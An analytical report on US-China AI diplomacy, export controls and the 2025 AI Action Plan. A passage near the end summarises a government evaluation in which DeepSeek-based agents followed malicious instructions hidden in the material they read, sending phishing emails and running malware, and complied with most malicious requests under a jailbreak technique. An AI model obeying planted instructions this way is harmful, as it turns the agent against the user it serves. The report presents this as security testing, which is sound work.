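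Only the Chinese readout reports that both sides recognised the risks of AI. This small admission came from the government whose interest in safety Washington was trying to judge, but it committed Beijing to nothing, and the ministry put AI's opportunities before its risks.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In March 2024, two months before the Geneva meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI for sustainable development without a vote. US officials told reporters they had negotiated "very hard" with China over the wording, and China became a co-sponsor. The United States later co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), issued after the presidents met in Lima that November, cites the two co-sponsorships as progress the leaders were building on.

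General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so co-sponsoring one is an easy way to look cooperative. Still, the hard bargaining suggests that diplomats cared about the wording. The two governments also completed a negotiation about AI while the chip controls were in force, which bears on the claim that the controls made cooperation impossible.

Cooperation was weaker on military AI. The United States had drafted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 governments had endorsed, but China-US Focus notes that Beijing declined to sign. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from Singapore, finds more generally that the period's summits and declarations had brought governments no meaningfully closer to binding rules, least of all for military uses. Beijing may have objected to the declaration's content or to its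 American authorship, so its refusal is weak evidence that China rejects limits on military AI as such.

### The memorandum and Sullivan's speech

The administration set out both halves of its policy on 24 October 2024. Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI, and Sullivan presented it in a speech to officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington.

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, warned that without fast and responsible adoption of AI the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". He wrote that competitors had made AI a top priority and might soon fund research at levels American developers could not match without government help. He also said foreign governments were "almost certainly" trying to obtain American AI advances for their own security goals,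 through methods that had included research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking. These passages state assumptions about what unnamed rivals want to acquire, but do not address what they would do with a lead.

Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden treated AI as dangerous regardless of who owns it. He wrote that systems without protections could cause harm "even without malicious intent", and his definition of AI safety covers accidents and unintended behaviour as well as misuse. Rivals could discuss such dangers, but the main remedy he described was American leadership, which would allow "like-minded entities" to reduce accidents and misuse together. China was not among them, so by this reasoning the American lead was itself a safety measure.

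Very little of the memorandum concerns dialogue with rivals. Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international AI rules, and told it to include "guidance on engaging with competitors". The proposed rules were to be as consistent as possible with a list of existing texts, including the American UN resolution that China had co-sponsored.

Sullivan was more direct in his speech. He said that America's rivals were in a "persistent quest to leapfrog our military and intelligence capabilities" and were "unlikely to be bound by the same principles and responsibilities and values". Later, he named China and said that the United States should always be willing to talk with it about AI, "to better understand risks and counter misperceptions", but that such meetings did not reduce American concern about China's conduct.

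These positions are consistent. Sullivan was predicting how rivals will use AI when he spoke about principles, whereas his case for dialogue is about mistakes, and a government can correct a rival's mistake about a weapon without sharing its values. But an official who thinks a rival unprincipled will discount much of what its delegates say, so talks will be more useful to that official for sending information than for collecting it.

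Sullivan also argued that safety work would help American agencies adopt AI faster, because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. He compared it to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. If he was right, the same safety knowledge would also help China's armed forces adopt AI faster. Sullivan did not draw this conclusion, but it could help explain why officials were willing to discuss risks in Geneva but unwilling to work with China on the technical side.

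The framework that the administration published with the memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. CSIS thought that this rule might complement diplomacy with China and that American officials had probably raised the subject in Geneva.

### Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, just over three weeks after Sullivan's speech. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said governments should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

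The United States had committed to human control over nuclear weapons in 2022, and RSIS reports that in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to do the same. One reason for urgency was the growth of China's arsenal, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put at about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021. The American stockpile was still far larger, at 3,708.

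The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American framework also covers the steps that inform that decision. A government could use AI to detect incoming missiles and advise its leader on a response, and still say it was honouring the statement if the leader gave the order. This would be so even if the order rested on a false alarm from the software. The statement does not define human control or include any means of verification.

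MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, regard Lima as a pair of parallel statements. They argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, that neither made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. If so, Beijing gave nothing up in Lima, and the statement is better evidence that the two governments' interests overlapped on this point than that either would give something up for an agreement.

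In the same meeting, Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and repeated that he would keep American technology from being used to undermine American security. Sixteen days later, the Commerce Department again tightened export controls on chips.

### What the dialogue assumed about China

Talks of this kind make sense only if Beijing has its own interest in avoiding AI accidents. This is a modest assumption, because even an expansionist state would not want software to start a nuclear war by mistake, or an AI system to escape the control of its own armed forces. The Lima statement and the Chinese readout from Geneva are fair evidence for it. They do not show that Beijing ranked safety above its other aims, and its delegates used part of the first meeting to protest against American restrictions, but the policy needed only some Chinese interest in safety.

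The officials also had to believe that misperception is a real danger. They said so repeatedly without describing a case involving AI, though one is easy to imagine. If Chinese commanders wrongly believed that an American AI system could launch weapons without a human order, they might read an ordinary alert as the start of an attack. An American official could tell them that the system requires a human order, but they would have to decide whether to believe it.

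Misperceptions of aims are harder to correct. Sullivan tried to correct one in August 2024, when he spent three days in Beijing with Chinese leaders and explained at length that the chip controls were narrow. In *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China*, Sullivan (2024) told reporters that the Chinese position in the meetings matched what Beijing said in public. His explanation had evidently not changed it. One reason may be that the Chinese view was partly correct, and dialogue is much less able to change an accurate belief than a false one. Within their range, the controls did deliberately hold back China's chip industry.

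Talks can also be useful to a government that does not expect to persuade the other side. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who values talks because they give Washington "visibility into where China is going". She argues that they would also help Washington understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This reason for talking requires no trust, but it gives Chinese delegates a good reason to reveal as little as possible, which would make the talks less useful for safety.

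The last assumption is that governments can reach limited agreements without trusting each other in general. The Lima agreement supports this for promises that each side would keep out of self-interest, but the assumption is untested for anything more demanding, such as a limit that one government would gain by secretly breaking. China-US Focus warned in June 2024 that even parallel statements would raise problems of verification and enforcement. It also doubted the value of a hotline for AI incidents, because earlier crisis communication arrangements between Washington and Beijing had worked badly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration nonetheless proposed a notification system for such incidents.

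None of this required Biden's officials to think that China's aims were friendly, or that talking would change them.

### Whether controls and talks fit together

In principle, the controls limit what China's armed forces can do with AI, while the talks reduce the chance that either country causes an unintended disaster. McGuire, who wants even tighter controls, argues that escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", as MacCarthy and Schonander report. The weakness of combining the two policies is that Washington used the controls to signal that it saw China's progress in AI as a threat, while its diplomats were trying to persuade Beijing that American aims were limited.

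Hawks suspected that China would use the talks to seek relief from the controls, and the account in China-US Focus supports that suspicion. It reports that the Chinese representatives in Geneva tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfer and proposed that the two countries consider joint AI research and development projects. Such projects could have given Chinese researchers some of the knowledge that American rules were meant to keep from them.

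The officials had answered this charge before the meeting by excluding both subjects. They held to that position, and the Commerce Department widened the controls after Geneva, in December 2024 and again in January 2025. The hawks were right about what China wanted, but they had little evidence that China got any of it. Asking for relief also does not prove bad faith, because a government that sincerely wanted to discuss AI safety and resented the controls would probably raise both.

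The opposite criticism is that the controls left the talks without substance. Wang gave Sullivan the Chinese version of this argument in August 2024, saying that no country should build its security on the insecurity of others and urging Washington to end its "suppression" of Chinese trade and technology, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). Soon after Geneva, RSIS took a more moderate view. It expected the controls to remain a source of friction because governments cannot fully separate one subject from the rest of their relations.

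Sullivan replied that the controls were targeted and that discussing them was useful even without agreement. He said a "vigorous give-and-take" in Beijing had clarified each side's concerns and let him explain "what we are doing and what we are not doing". His officials could add that they had never promised results from Geneva, so the lack of results was not a failure by their own standard.

The record partly supports this second charge, but not its strongest form. Despite the controls, the presidents agreed to talks four weeks after a major new chip rule and made the nuclear statement a year later. But the controls did take up time in meetings meant for other subjects. More importantly, by refusing to discuss them, Washington withheld the concession Beijing most wanted. That left only agreements China would make without getting anything in return, such as the nuclear statement. Offering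 chips in exchange for safety promises might have achieved more, but the administration would have had to give up part of a policy it considered vital in return for promises it had no tested way to check.

### Why Geneva had no second round

American officials had described Geneva as groundwork for later rounds, and in August 2024 a second round seemed close. The Chinese ministry reported that Wang and Sullivan had agreed to hold it "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only progress and next steps on AI safety and risk. Sullivan told reporters that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round". Neither government named a date, and the Lima readout in November did not announce a meeting.

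The two governments' readouts do not explain the delay, so the reasons have to be inferred. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute it to a mismatch between the delegations. They argue that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Yang's position supports this, but the official list of participants weakens it, since the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator all attended. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe Geneva as a meeting about military AI. That is hard to reconcile with the two governments' own descriptions and with the absence of both defence ministries from the list. The mismatch was probably real among senior delegates but smaller among the others.

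The controls are another likely cause. They were a main Chinese grievance in Geneva and again in August, and Beijing had little to gain from a second meeting on the same terms. But it agreed in August to hold one, which suggests the dispute slowed the dialogue but did not end it.

A lack of topics to discuss is a less likely reason. On 7 August 2024 an unofficial group of Americans and Chinese held the second meeting of its AI dialogue by video. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024) lists Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, among the participants, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief, as a co-chair of the American delegation. Such groups can meet more easily than governments because their members do not commit anyone to a policy.

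Timing may have mattered as much as any of this. By late August the American election was ten weeks away, and Sullivan said that Chinese leaders recognised elections and transitions as sensitive periods. After Trump won, Chinese officials had reason to wait for the administration that would have to carry out whatever they discussed. RSIS had warned in May that Trump might suspend the talks. The State Department's strategy, with its guidance on engaging with competitors, was not due until 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

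## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the aim of winning the race

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had signed the order in October 2023, about two weeks before he met Xi at Woodside. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump gave no China-related reason for the repeal. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order among 78 actions he revoked together. In the opening paragraph, he attacks Biden's policies on diversity, borders and climate but does not mention AI. Trump also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums, including the one on AI, and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

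Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave three senior officials 180 days to produce a plan for doing so, and told them to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might stand in the way. He did not mention China or any other rival in this order either. The obstacles he identified were existing American AI policies and American AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

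Trump declared the goal of dominance before the alarm over China's progress. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but American investors took another week to react. A president can want his country to dominate an industry for jobs, profits or military strength without any particular view of its rivals, so his declaration is weak evidence of what he thought Beijing wanted.

### The reaction to DeepSeek

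On 27 January 2025, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) quotes Trump calling DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". Trump also described its innovations as good "because you don't have to spend as much money". That remark fits a commercial rivalry, in which American firms can copy a competitor's cheaper methods, better than it fits a belief that every Chinese advance is a military threat. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Meyer that national security officials would be less pleased than people who cared mainly about the technology.

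David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's order. He said that Biden's rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But according to Meyer, China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. If so, R1 is poor evidence that such rules make a country fall behind in a race, since DeepSeek built it in a country that had them.

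R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the American frontier with less computing power than many investors had thought necessary. It was uncertain how much less, because DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for training left out earlier research and experiments. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, later told a House committee that DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek reported training V3 on Nvidia's H800, and Clark thought it had probably bought the chips before the October 2023 controls took effect. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, so the gap in that rule helped DeepSeek develop R1.

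Critics said the export controls had only forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Bresnick replied that it was too early to tell. He estimated that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by 10 to 15 per cent, and he expected the gap to grow as American firms installed newer chips.

All of this is evidence about capabilities, and R1 provided much less evidence about intentions. DeepSeek let anyone download the model, which would be an odd way for Beijing to guard a strategic advantage. But free distribution could also help make other countries rely on Chinese technology, and in February Vice President JD Vance warned other governments about cheap technology from authoritarian states.

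### Vance's warning in Paris

Vance told delegates at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that no one would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Most of his complaints concerned Europe. He criticised the European Union's rules on online content and data protection, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

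About ten minutes into the speech, he said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI software to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He warned that buying cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment from an authoritarian state meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would seek to seize its information infrastructure. He did not name China in this passage, but Chinese companies are the best-known exporters of both products.

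This was a much stronger claim about intentions than anything in Trump's two orders. Vance was saying that an authoritarian government with a lead in technology would use its exports to gain control over the countries that bought them. He offered no example beyond his listeners' own experience. The mechanism is plausible, because a company that maintains a country's network may be able to get into it, and a government with power over the company can demand that access. But this shows only that the government would have an opportunity to gain control, and American suppliers have the same opportunity.

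Vance also said, when talking about buying equipment, that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term". Applied generally, this would rule out any AI agreement with Beijing. But a government that has negotiated a right to inspect is in a stronger position than a buyer who cannot see inside the product.

Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* that more than 60 countries, including China, signed a joint statement at the summit, but that the United States did not. China's signature, like its co-sponsorship of the American UN resolution in 2024, required little of it and is weak evidence of its aims. The US refusal is at least as consistent with Vance's complaints about regulation as with any belief about China.

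### What the AI companies said about China

The White House asked the public that winter what its plan should contain. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, replied on 6 March that it strongly supported action to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership" in AI. Its six recommendations included tighter chip controls and government oversight of national security tests on models, according to Jones (2025) in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Anthropic objected in particular to sales of Nvidia's H20, which fell just below the 2023 limits. It said the chip "can be used to train and run powerful models", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

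OpenAI went further a week later. Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that democratic AI had to prevail over the party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". He judged R1 to be at best equal to several American models, but saw it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

Lehane listed four Chinese advantages:

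- An authoritarian government can quickly gather data, energy, talent and money.
- Beijing can coerce countries that want AI tools and infrastructure funds into adopting Chinese systems.
- American states were passing AI laws that are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.
- Chinese developers are unlikely to respect copyright, while some democracies limit what their own developers can use.

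The last two are really complaints about laws in democratic countries, and OpenAI asked for relief from both. It wanted the federal government to protect the company's freedom to train on copyrighted work and to override state rules on frontier models, as state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) accused OpenAI of having "played the geopolitical card" against a competitor, and called this a "tiresome trope" that Americans had already used against Huawei and TikTok.

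Lehane's argument may be correct despite being self-interested, but it conflates two claims about DeepSeek. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "could" compel the company to manipulate its models, and in the next sentence called the company "state-controlled". His evidence was that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. A legal power to compel a company is a good reason to keep its products out of a power station, but it does not show that officials direct what the company builds.

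Lehane suggested that the government test foreign models for back doors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to take control, and the White House adopted the idea in July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own comments, but still called for strict export controls.

### Ecosystems and the space race

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, signed by Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They describe a race for dominance in which whoever "has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. By an ecosystem they seem to mean everything from chips and data centres to models and applications.

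This claim is plausible for technical standards. If most of the world's engineers learn to work with American chips and models, they will write software for them, and newcomers will find it easier to do the same. But standards also include laws, and the claim is doubtful for those. In Paris, Vance had complained that European rules on data and online content were binding American companies. Europe has a smaller AI industry than the United States, but it can set rules for American firms because they want its customers. Having the largest ecosystem is evidently not the only way to set standards.

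The officials also don't say how to measure the largest ecosystem. If the measure is the power of the best models, the United States should keep its chips away from China, but selling chips to China might help if the measure is the number of developers who use American technology. The administration was soon arguing over such sales.

The officials then compare AI to the space race, which they say the United States and its allies must win again. The Moon landing gave that race a clear finish. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but neither gave it a lasting lead. AI has no agreed equivalent of the Moon landing, and the officials do not suggest one, so it is unclear how anyone would know that the race was over. The two superpowers also negotiated while they competed, and in 1967, two years before the landing, they signed a treaty that banned nuclear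 weapons in orbit.

### Where China appears in the plan

*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), a summary for the legal website Lawfare, described the aim as AI supremacy "in the race with China". The plan's introduction does not name the other country in the race, though most readers will have taken it to be China. The White House names China in only three places and elsewhere writes of "adversaries", "rivals" and "competitors". The table lists the main passages of both kinds.

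| Subject | What the White House wrote | Names China | Belief it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Test them for party talking points and censorship | Yes | Chinese AI spreads the party's views |
| Electricity | American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid | Yes | China can power a challenge to the American lead |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence | Yes | Chinese participants want to shape the rules for surveillance |
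| Foreign frontier projects | Collect and share intelligence on them | No | A rival could build something dangerous without announcing it |
| American data centres | Keep out adversaries' hardware and software | No | Adversaries would exploit access |
| AI chips | Check where they are after sale | No | Buyers will smuggle them |
| Chip-making equipment | Control components as well as whole machines | No | Rivals would use their own chips against American security |
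| Allies | Press them to match American controls, if necessary with tariffs | No | Rivals will buy from whoever still sells |
| Models used in the American economy | Look for back doors and foreign influence | No | An adversary might plant them |

The passage on Chinese models rests on the best evidence. Chinese law requires AI services to follow the party line on sensitive subjects, and anyone can test a Chinese chatbot by asking about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Such a test can show that a model repeats official views, but not whether Beijing wants to persuade foreigners, because a company may train a model to satisfy censors at home and export the same model without further thought.

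The chip proposal addresses a weakness in the older controls, which gave officials no way to know where a chip went after its sale. The White House wanted to explore putting "location verification features" in the chips. In one proposed method, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This would detect a smuggled chip but not a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia.

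The White House also wanted new controls on the components of chip-making machines, since the existing rules covered major systems but omitted many of their parts. A Chinese toolmaker could therefore buy foreign parts and assemble a machine it could not buy whole. The proposal continues Biden's policy of holding back China's chip industry, and it is hard to explain as a precaution about particular military buyers.

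The AI Action Plan deals most directly with Chinese diplomacy in its section on international bodies. It says that too many AI governance efforts, in organisations including the United Nations and the G7, have promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct. It also says that Chinese companies have influenced some of these efforts in an attempt "to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". It calls for American diplomats to argue for innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

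The AI Action Plan does not propose talks with Beijing, although a third of it is about diplomacy and security and it describes dangers that would worry any government. It says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI where lives are at stake. It also warns that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens. To prevent this, the plan calls for other countries to adopt American-style safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But it mentions only "allies and partners", so someone who wanted to make a pathogen could place an order with a Chinese supplier.

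### The case for racing

The strongest argument for the AI Action Plan does not depend on Beijing's intentions. The plan expects AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". If that is roughly right, a country that falls far behind will lose ground both economically and militarily, whoever is ahead. The plan says that the United States leads in data centres, chips and models, but could lose this position through slow permits, an ageing grid and reluctance to adopt the technology.

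Other countries will buy AI from someone, and the White House wanted American companies to sell them complete packages of hardware, models and software, because failing to do so would send those countries "to our rivals". A government that has trained its staff and built its public services on a Chinese system will find it expensive to leave. Beijing would then have some leverage over that government, even if it had not planned to, and could decide later how to use it. In the White House's announcement of the plan, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and said that the world should continue "to run on American technology".

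An American lead is also useful for safety. The officials reason that the risks found in American frontier models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Being ahead gives the government time to prepare, for example by testing whether the newest models help with cyberattacks before a hostile state has equally capable models.

This is a respectable case for investing at home and selling abroad, and it would apply almost unchanged if the main competitor were Japan. The rest of the plan depends on beliefs about China in particular.

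### Beliefs the plan depends on

The AI Action Plan describes a race for dominance, which implies that Beijing also wants to dominate, but it presents no direct evidence that Beijing does. The passages that name China concern its power grid, the content of its models and lobbying by its companies, and each has a more ordinary explanation. China might be building power stations because its factories need electricity, for example. If Beijing's main aims were to use AI throughout its economy and to stop depending on American chips, both governments could get most of what they wanted. At a minimum, the plan assumes that Chinese companies will take any market the Americans leave open, which seems a safe assumption. The language of its introduction also assumes that Beijing wants dominance, and the plan treats this as too obvious to need support.

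The Action Plan also assumes that someone can win, in the sense of gaining a lasting lead. But it describes American models as a preview of the capabilities adversaries will have "in the near future", which would make the lead a matter of months or a few years. DeepSeek's R1 also suggested that the lead was short, as OpenAI had told the White House in March. A lasting victory would be more plausible if a leading AI system could speed up its own improvement until no rival could catch up, but the White House did not make that argument in July 2025. Without it, winning means gaining a temporary advantage that the United States would have to keep renewing, as Sullivan's earlier policy of seeking the largest possible lead had implied.

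Finally, the plan makes sense only if Chinese proposals on AI governance are mainly bids for influence. Some of them probably are, since Chinese companies that sell facial recognition have an obvious interest in the standards for it. But a proposal can serve its author's interests and still address a real problem, and the White House was openly trying to use American influence in the same organisations. Three days after the plan's release, Beijing published a governance plan of its own, which an official who followed the American document would have assumed was a bid for influence before reading it. If officials assume that motive for everything Beijing proposes, they can't distinguish a sincere offer on safety from an insincere one.

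The plan's omission of talks with China might reflect a belief that Beijing would not keep its word, that AI's dangers were too distant to discuss, or that the Geneva dialogue had achieved little. The text is compatible with all three, so the omission does not show that Trump's advisers thought any agreement with China impossible.

### How the government tested DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, got the job of examining Chinese models. Biden's administration had set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's renamed it in June 2025. On 30 September it published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May update, and the newer V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

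The American models did better on most measures. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best of them solved over 20 per cent more problems than the best DeepSeek model. The Center also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, finding that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

The largest differences were in security. Testers gave the models ordinary tasks as agents, using software on a person's behalf, and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow those instructions. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with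 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results on hidden instructions are a serious warning for a company choosing a model to handle its email, but they are much more limited as evidence about China. The Center tested only one Chinese developer, so it could not tell whether the weaknesses were typical of Chinese AI or particular to DeepSeek. A model may give way to malicious requests because its developer spent little on safety training. Lehane had attributed DeepSeek's permissiveness to the party's attitude to American intellectual property, but neglect explains it at least as well, and Beijing has no evident reason to want Chinese agents that any criminal can hijack.

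The choice of models to compare also affects the size of the gaps. The cost figure depends on which American model is used, and OpenAI designed GPT-5-mini to be small and cheap. The American group included closed models, which developers run on their own servers and can add safeguards to, while anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without added safeguards. Comparing only downloadable models from several countries would have better tested whether nationality made the difference.

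The results on party narratives have a clearer link to the Chinese state, because Chinese law, rather than carelessness, explains them. However, an American government agency decided which statements counted as misleading, under a plan whose declared purpose was American dominance. That does not make its judgements wrong, but foreign governments choosing between American and Chinese models had reason to want an independent assessment. The published findings did not include a deliberate back door, which would have been the strongest evidence of hostile intent.

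### Whether only the tone changed

Judged by the export rules alone, US policy could appear to have changed little since Biden. In 2022 Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips, and Trump's officials later wanted dominance. Both administrations restricted chips and chip-making machines, and both used the foreign direct product rule to reach goods made in other countries. Neither trusted Chinese buyers' statements about how they would use the chips. The concern that allies would sell what American firms could not was also an old one. On this view, Trump's advisers expressed the same position more bluntly than Biden's, and Beijing had been complaining about containment since well before the tone changed.

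That describes the controls well as the plan presents them, although the administration's chip sales in the following months complicate it. It is less accurate about the rest of the world. In his last week in office, Biden tried to ration AI chips in most countries, partly to stop the chips from reaching China. The Trump administration dropped that rule and wanted to sell those countries as much American AI as they would buy. Officials in both administrations worried about Chinese influence, but Biden's were more afraid that chips would leak to China, while Trump's were more afraid that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. If the second fear is right, Biden's rule underestimated the harm done by each restriction on a friendly country.

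The purpose of the American lead also changed. Biden had justified it partly as a means of making AI safer, and had expected safety research to be useful in its own right. The 2025 plan keeps some of that work, including research on how models reach their answers and tests of whether they can help with chemical and biological weapons, but it treats regulation mainly as a handicap in the race. This gives beliefs about China a new role in American politics, because anyone who proposes an American safety rule must now answer the objection that it will benefit Beijing.

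The two administrations' strategies differ most on diplomacy. Biden's 2024 memorandum had at least asked the State Department for guidance on engaging with competitors, and his officials had assumed that Beijing shared an interest in avoiding accidents. Trump's advisers neither accepted nor rejected that assumption, and their strategy made no use of it. The practical loss in July 2025 was small, because the Geneva dialogue had already gone more than a year without a second round. The loss would have been greater in a crisis, when officials who had never discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts would have had to begin such talks.

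The administration's later conduct suggests that it had no fixed objection to such talks. When Bessent defended them in 2026, he doubted that China would be taking part if it were ahead. In his view, the United States could negotiate because it was winning, so racing was compatible with talking to Beijing.

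## The Trump administration's dispute over selling AI chips to China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The same day, the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The federal prosecutor in charge called such chips "integral to modern military applications". The two announcements were legally consistent, since a government can license some sales and still prosecute smugglers, but they reflected different beliefs about how much harm the chips would do in Chinese hands. The administration had been acting on both beliefs all year.

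### The H20, banned and then taxed

Officials began by tightening export controls. In April 2025 they told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, because Chinese buyers might put the chip in a supercomputer. The Biden administration had worried about the same thing in 2022. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which set worldwide licence requirements and national ceilings on chip exports. Officials said that the framework would have stifled American innovation and given dozens of friendly countries second-tier status. American companies and allied governments had also protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce promised a replacement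 but described it only vaguely, and exporters became unsure which older rules still applied. A year later officials had to confirm that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences.

Also on 13 May, Commerce warned companies that using Ascend AI chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, could breach American export law. At that point the administration was trying to keep American chips out of China and Chinese chips out of other markets.

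In mid-July the administration reversed the H20 decision, and officials gave two explanations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also told reporters that the H20 was part of the trade deal on rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the chip a "negotiating chip". The addiction argument depends on a theory about how Chinese developers and their government behave, while the trade argument depends only on a belief that the magnets were worth more than the chips.

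In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump called the chip obsolete and said he had first asked for 20 per cent. A payment does not reduce a military risk, so the arrangement makes sense only if Trump thought the risk was small or worth taking for the money and the trade deal.

Fortune (2025) cites reports from that month that Chinese officials were already pressing companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The officials questioned whether the chips were secure because Americans had been discussing back doors and kill switches for them. The White House had also proposed location checks in its AI Action Plan weeks earlier, so the US officials who wanted to track chips had made it harder for their colleagues to sell them.

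### Busan and the H200

At the end of September 2025, the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms, closing a gap that had let listed companies buy through subsidiaries. China responded with sweeping new controls on rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, they agreed to suspend both measures for a year, so the United States gave up this protection in return for access to rare earths. The US suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

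Before the meeting, Trump had said he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the most advanced on the market, but afterwards he said the subject had not come up. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had advised against offering the chips. Lutnick defended sales of the much less capable H20, so he and the critics of the H20 decision disagreed more about which chips to withhold from China than about whether to withhold any.

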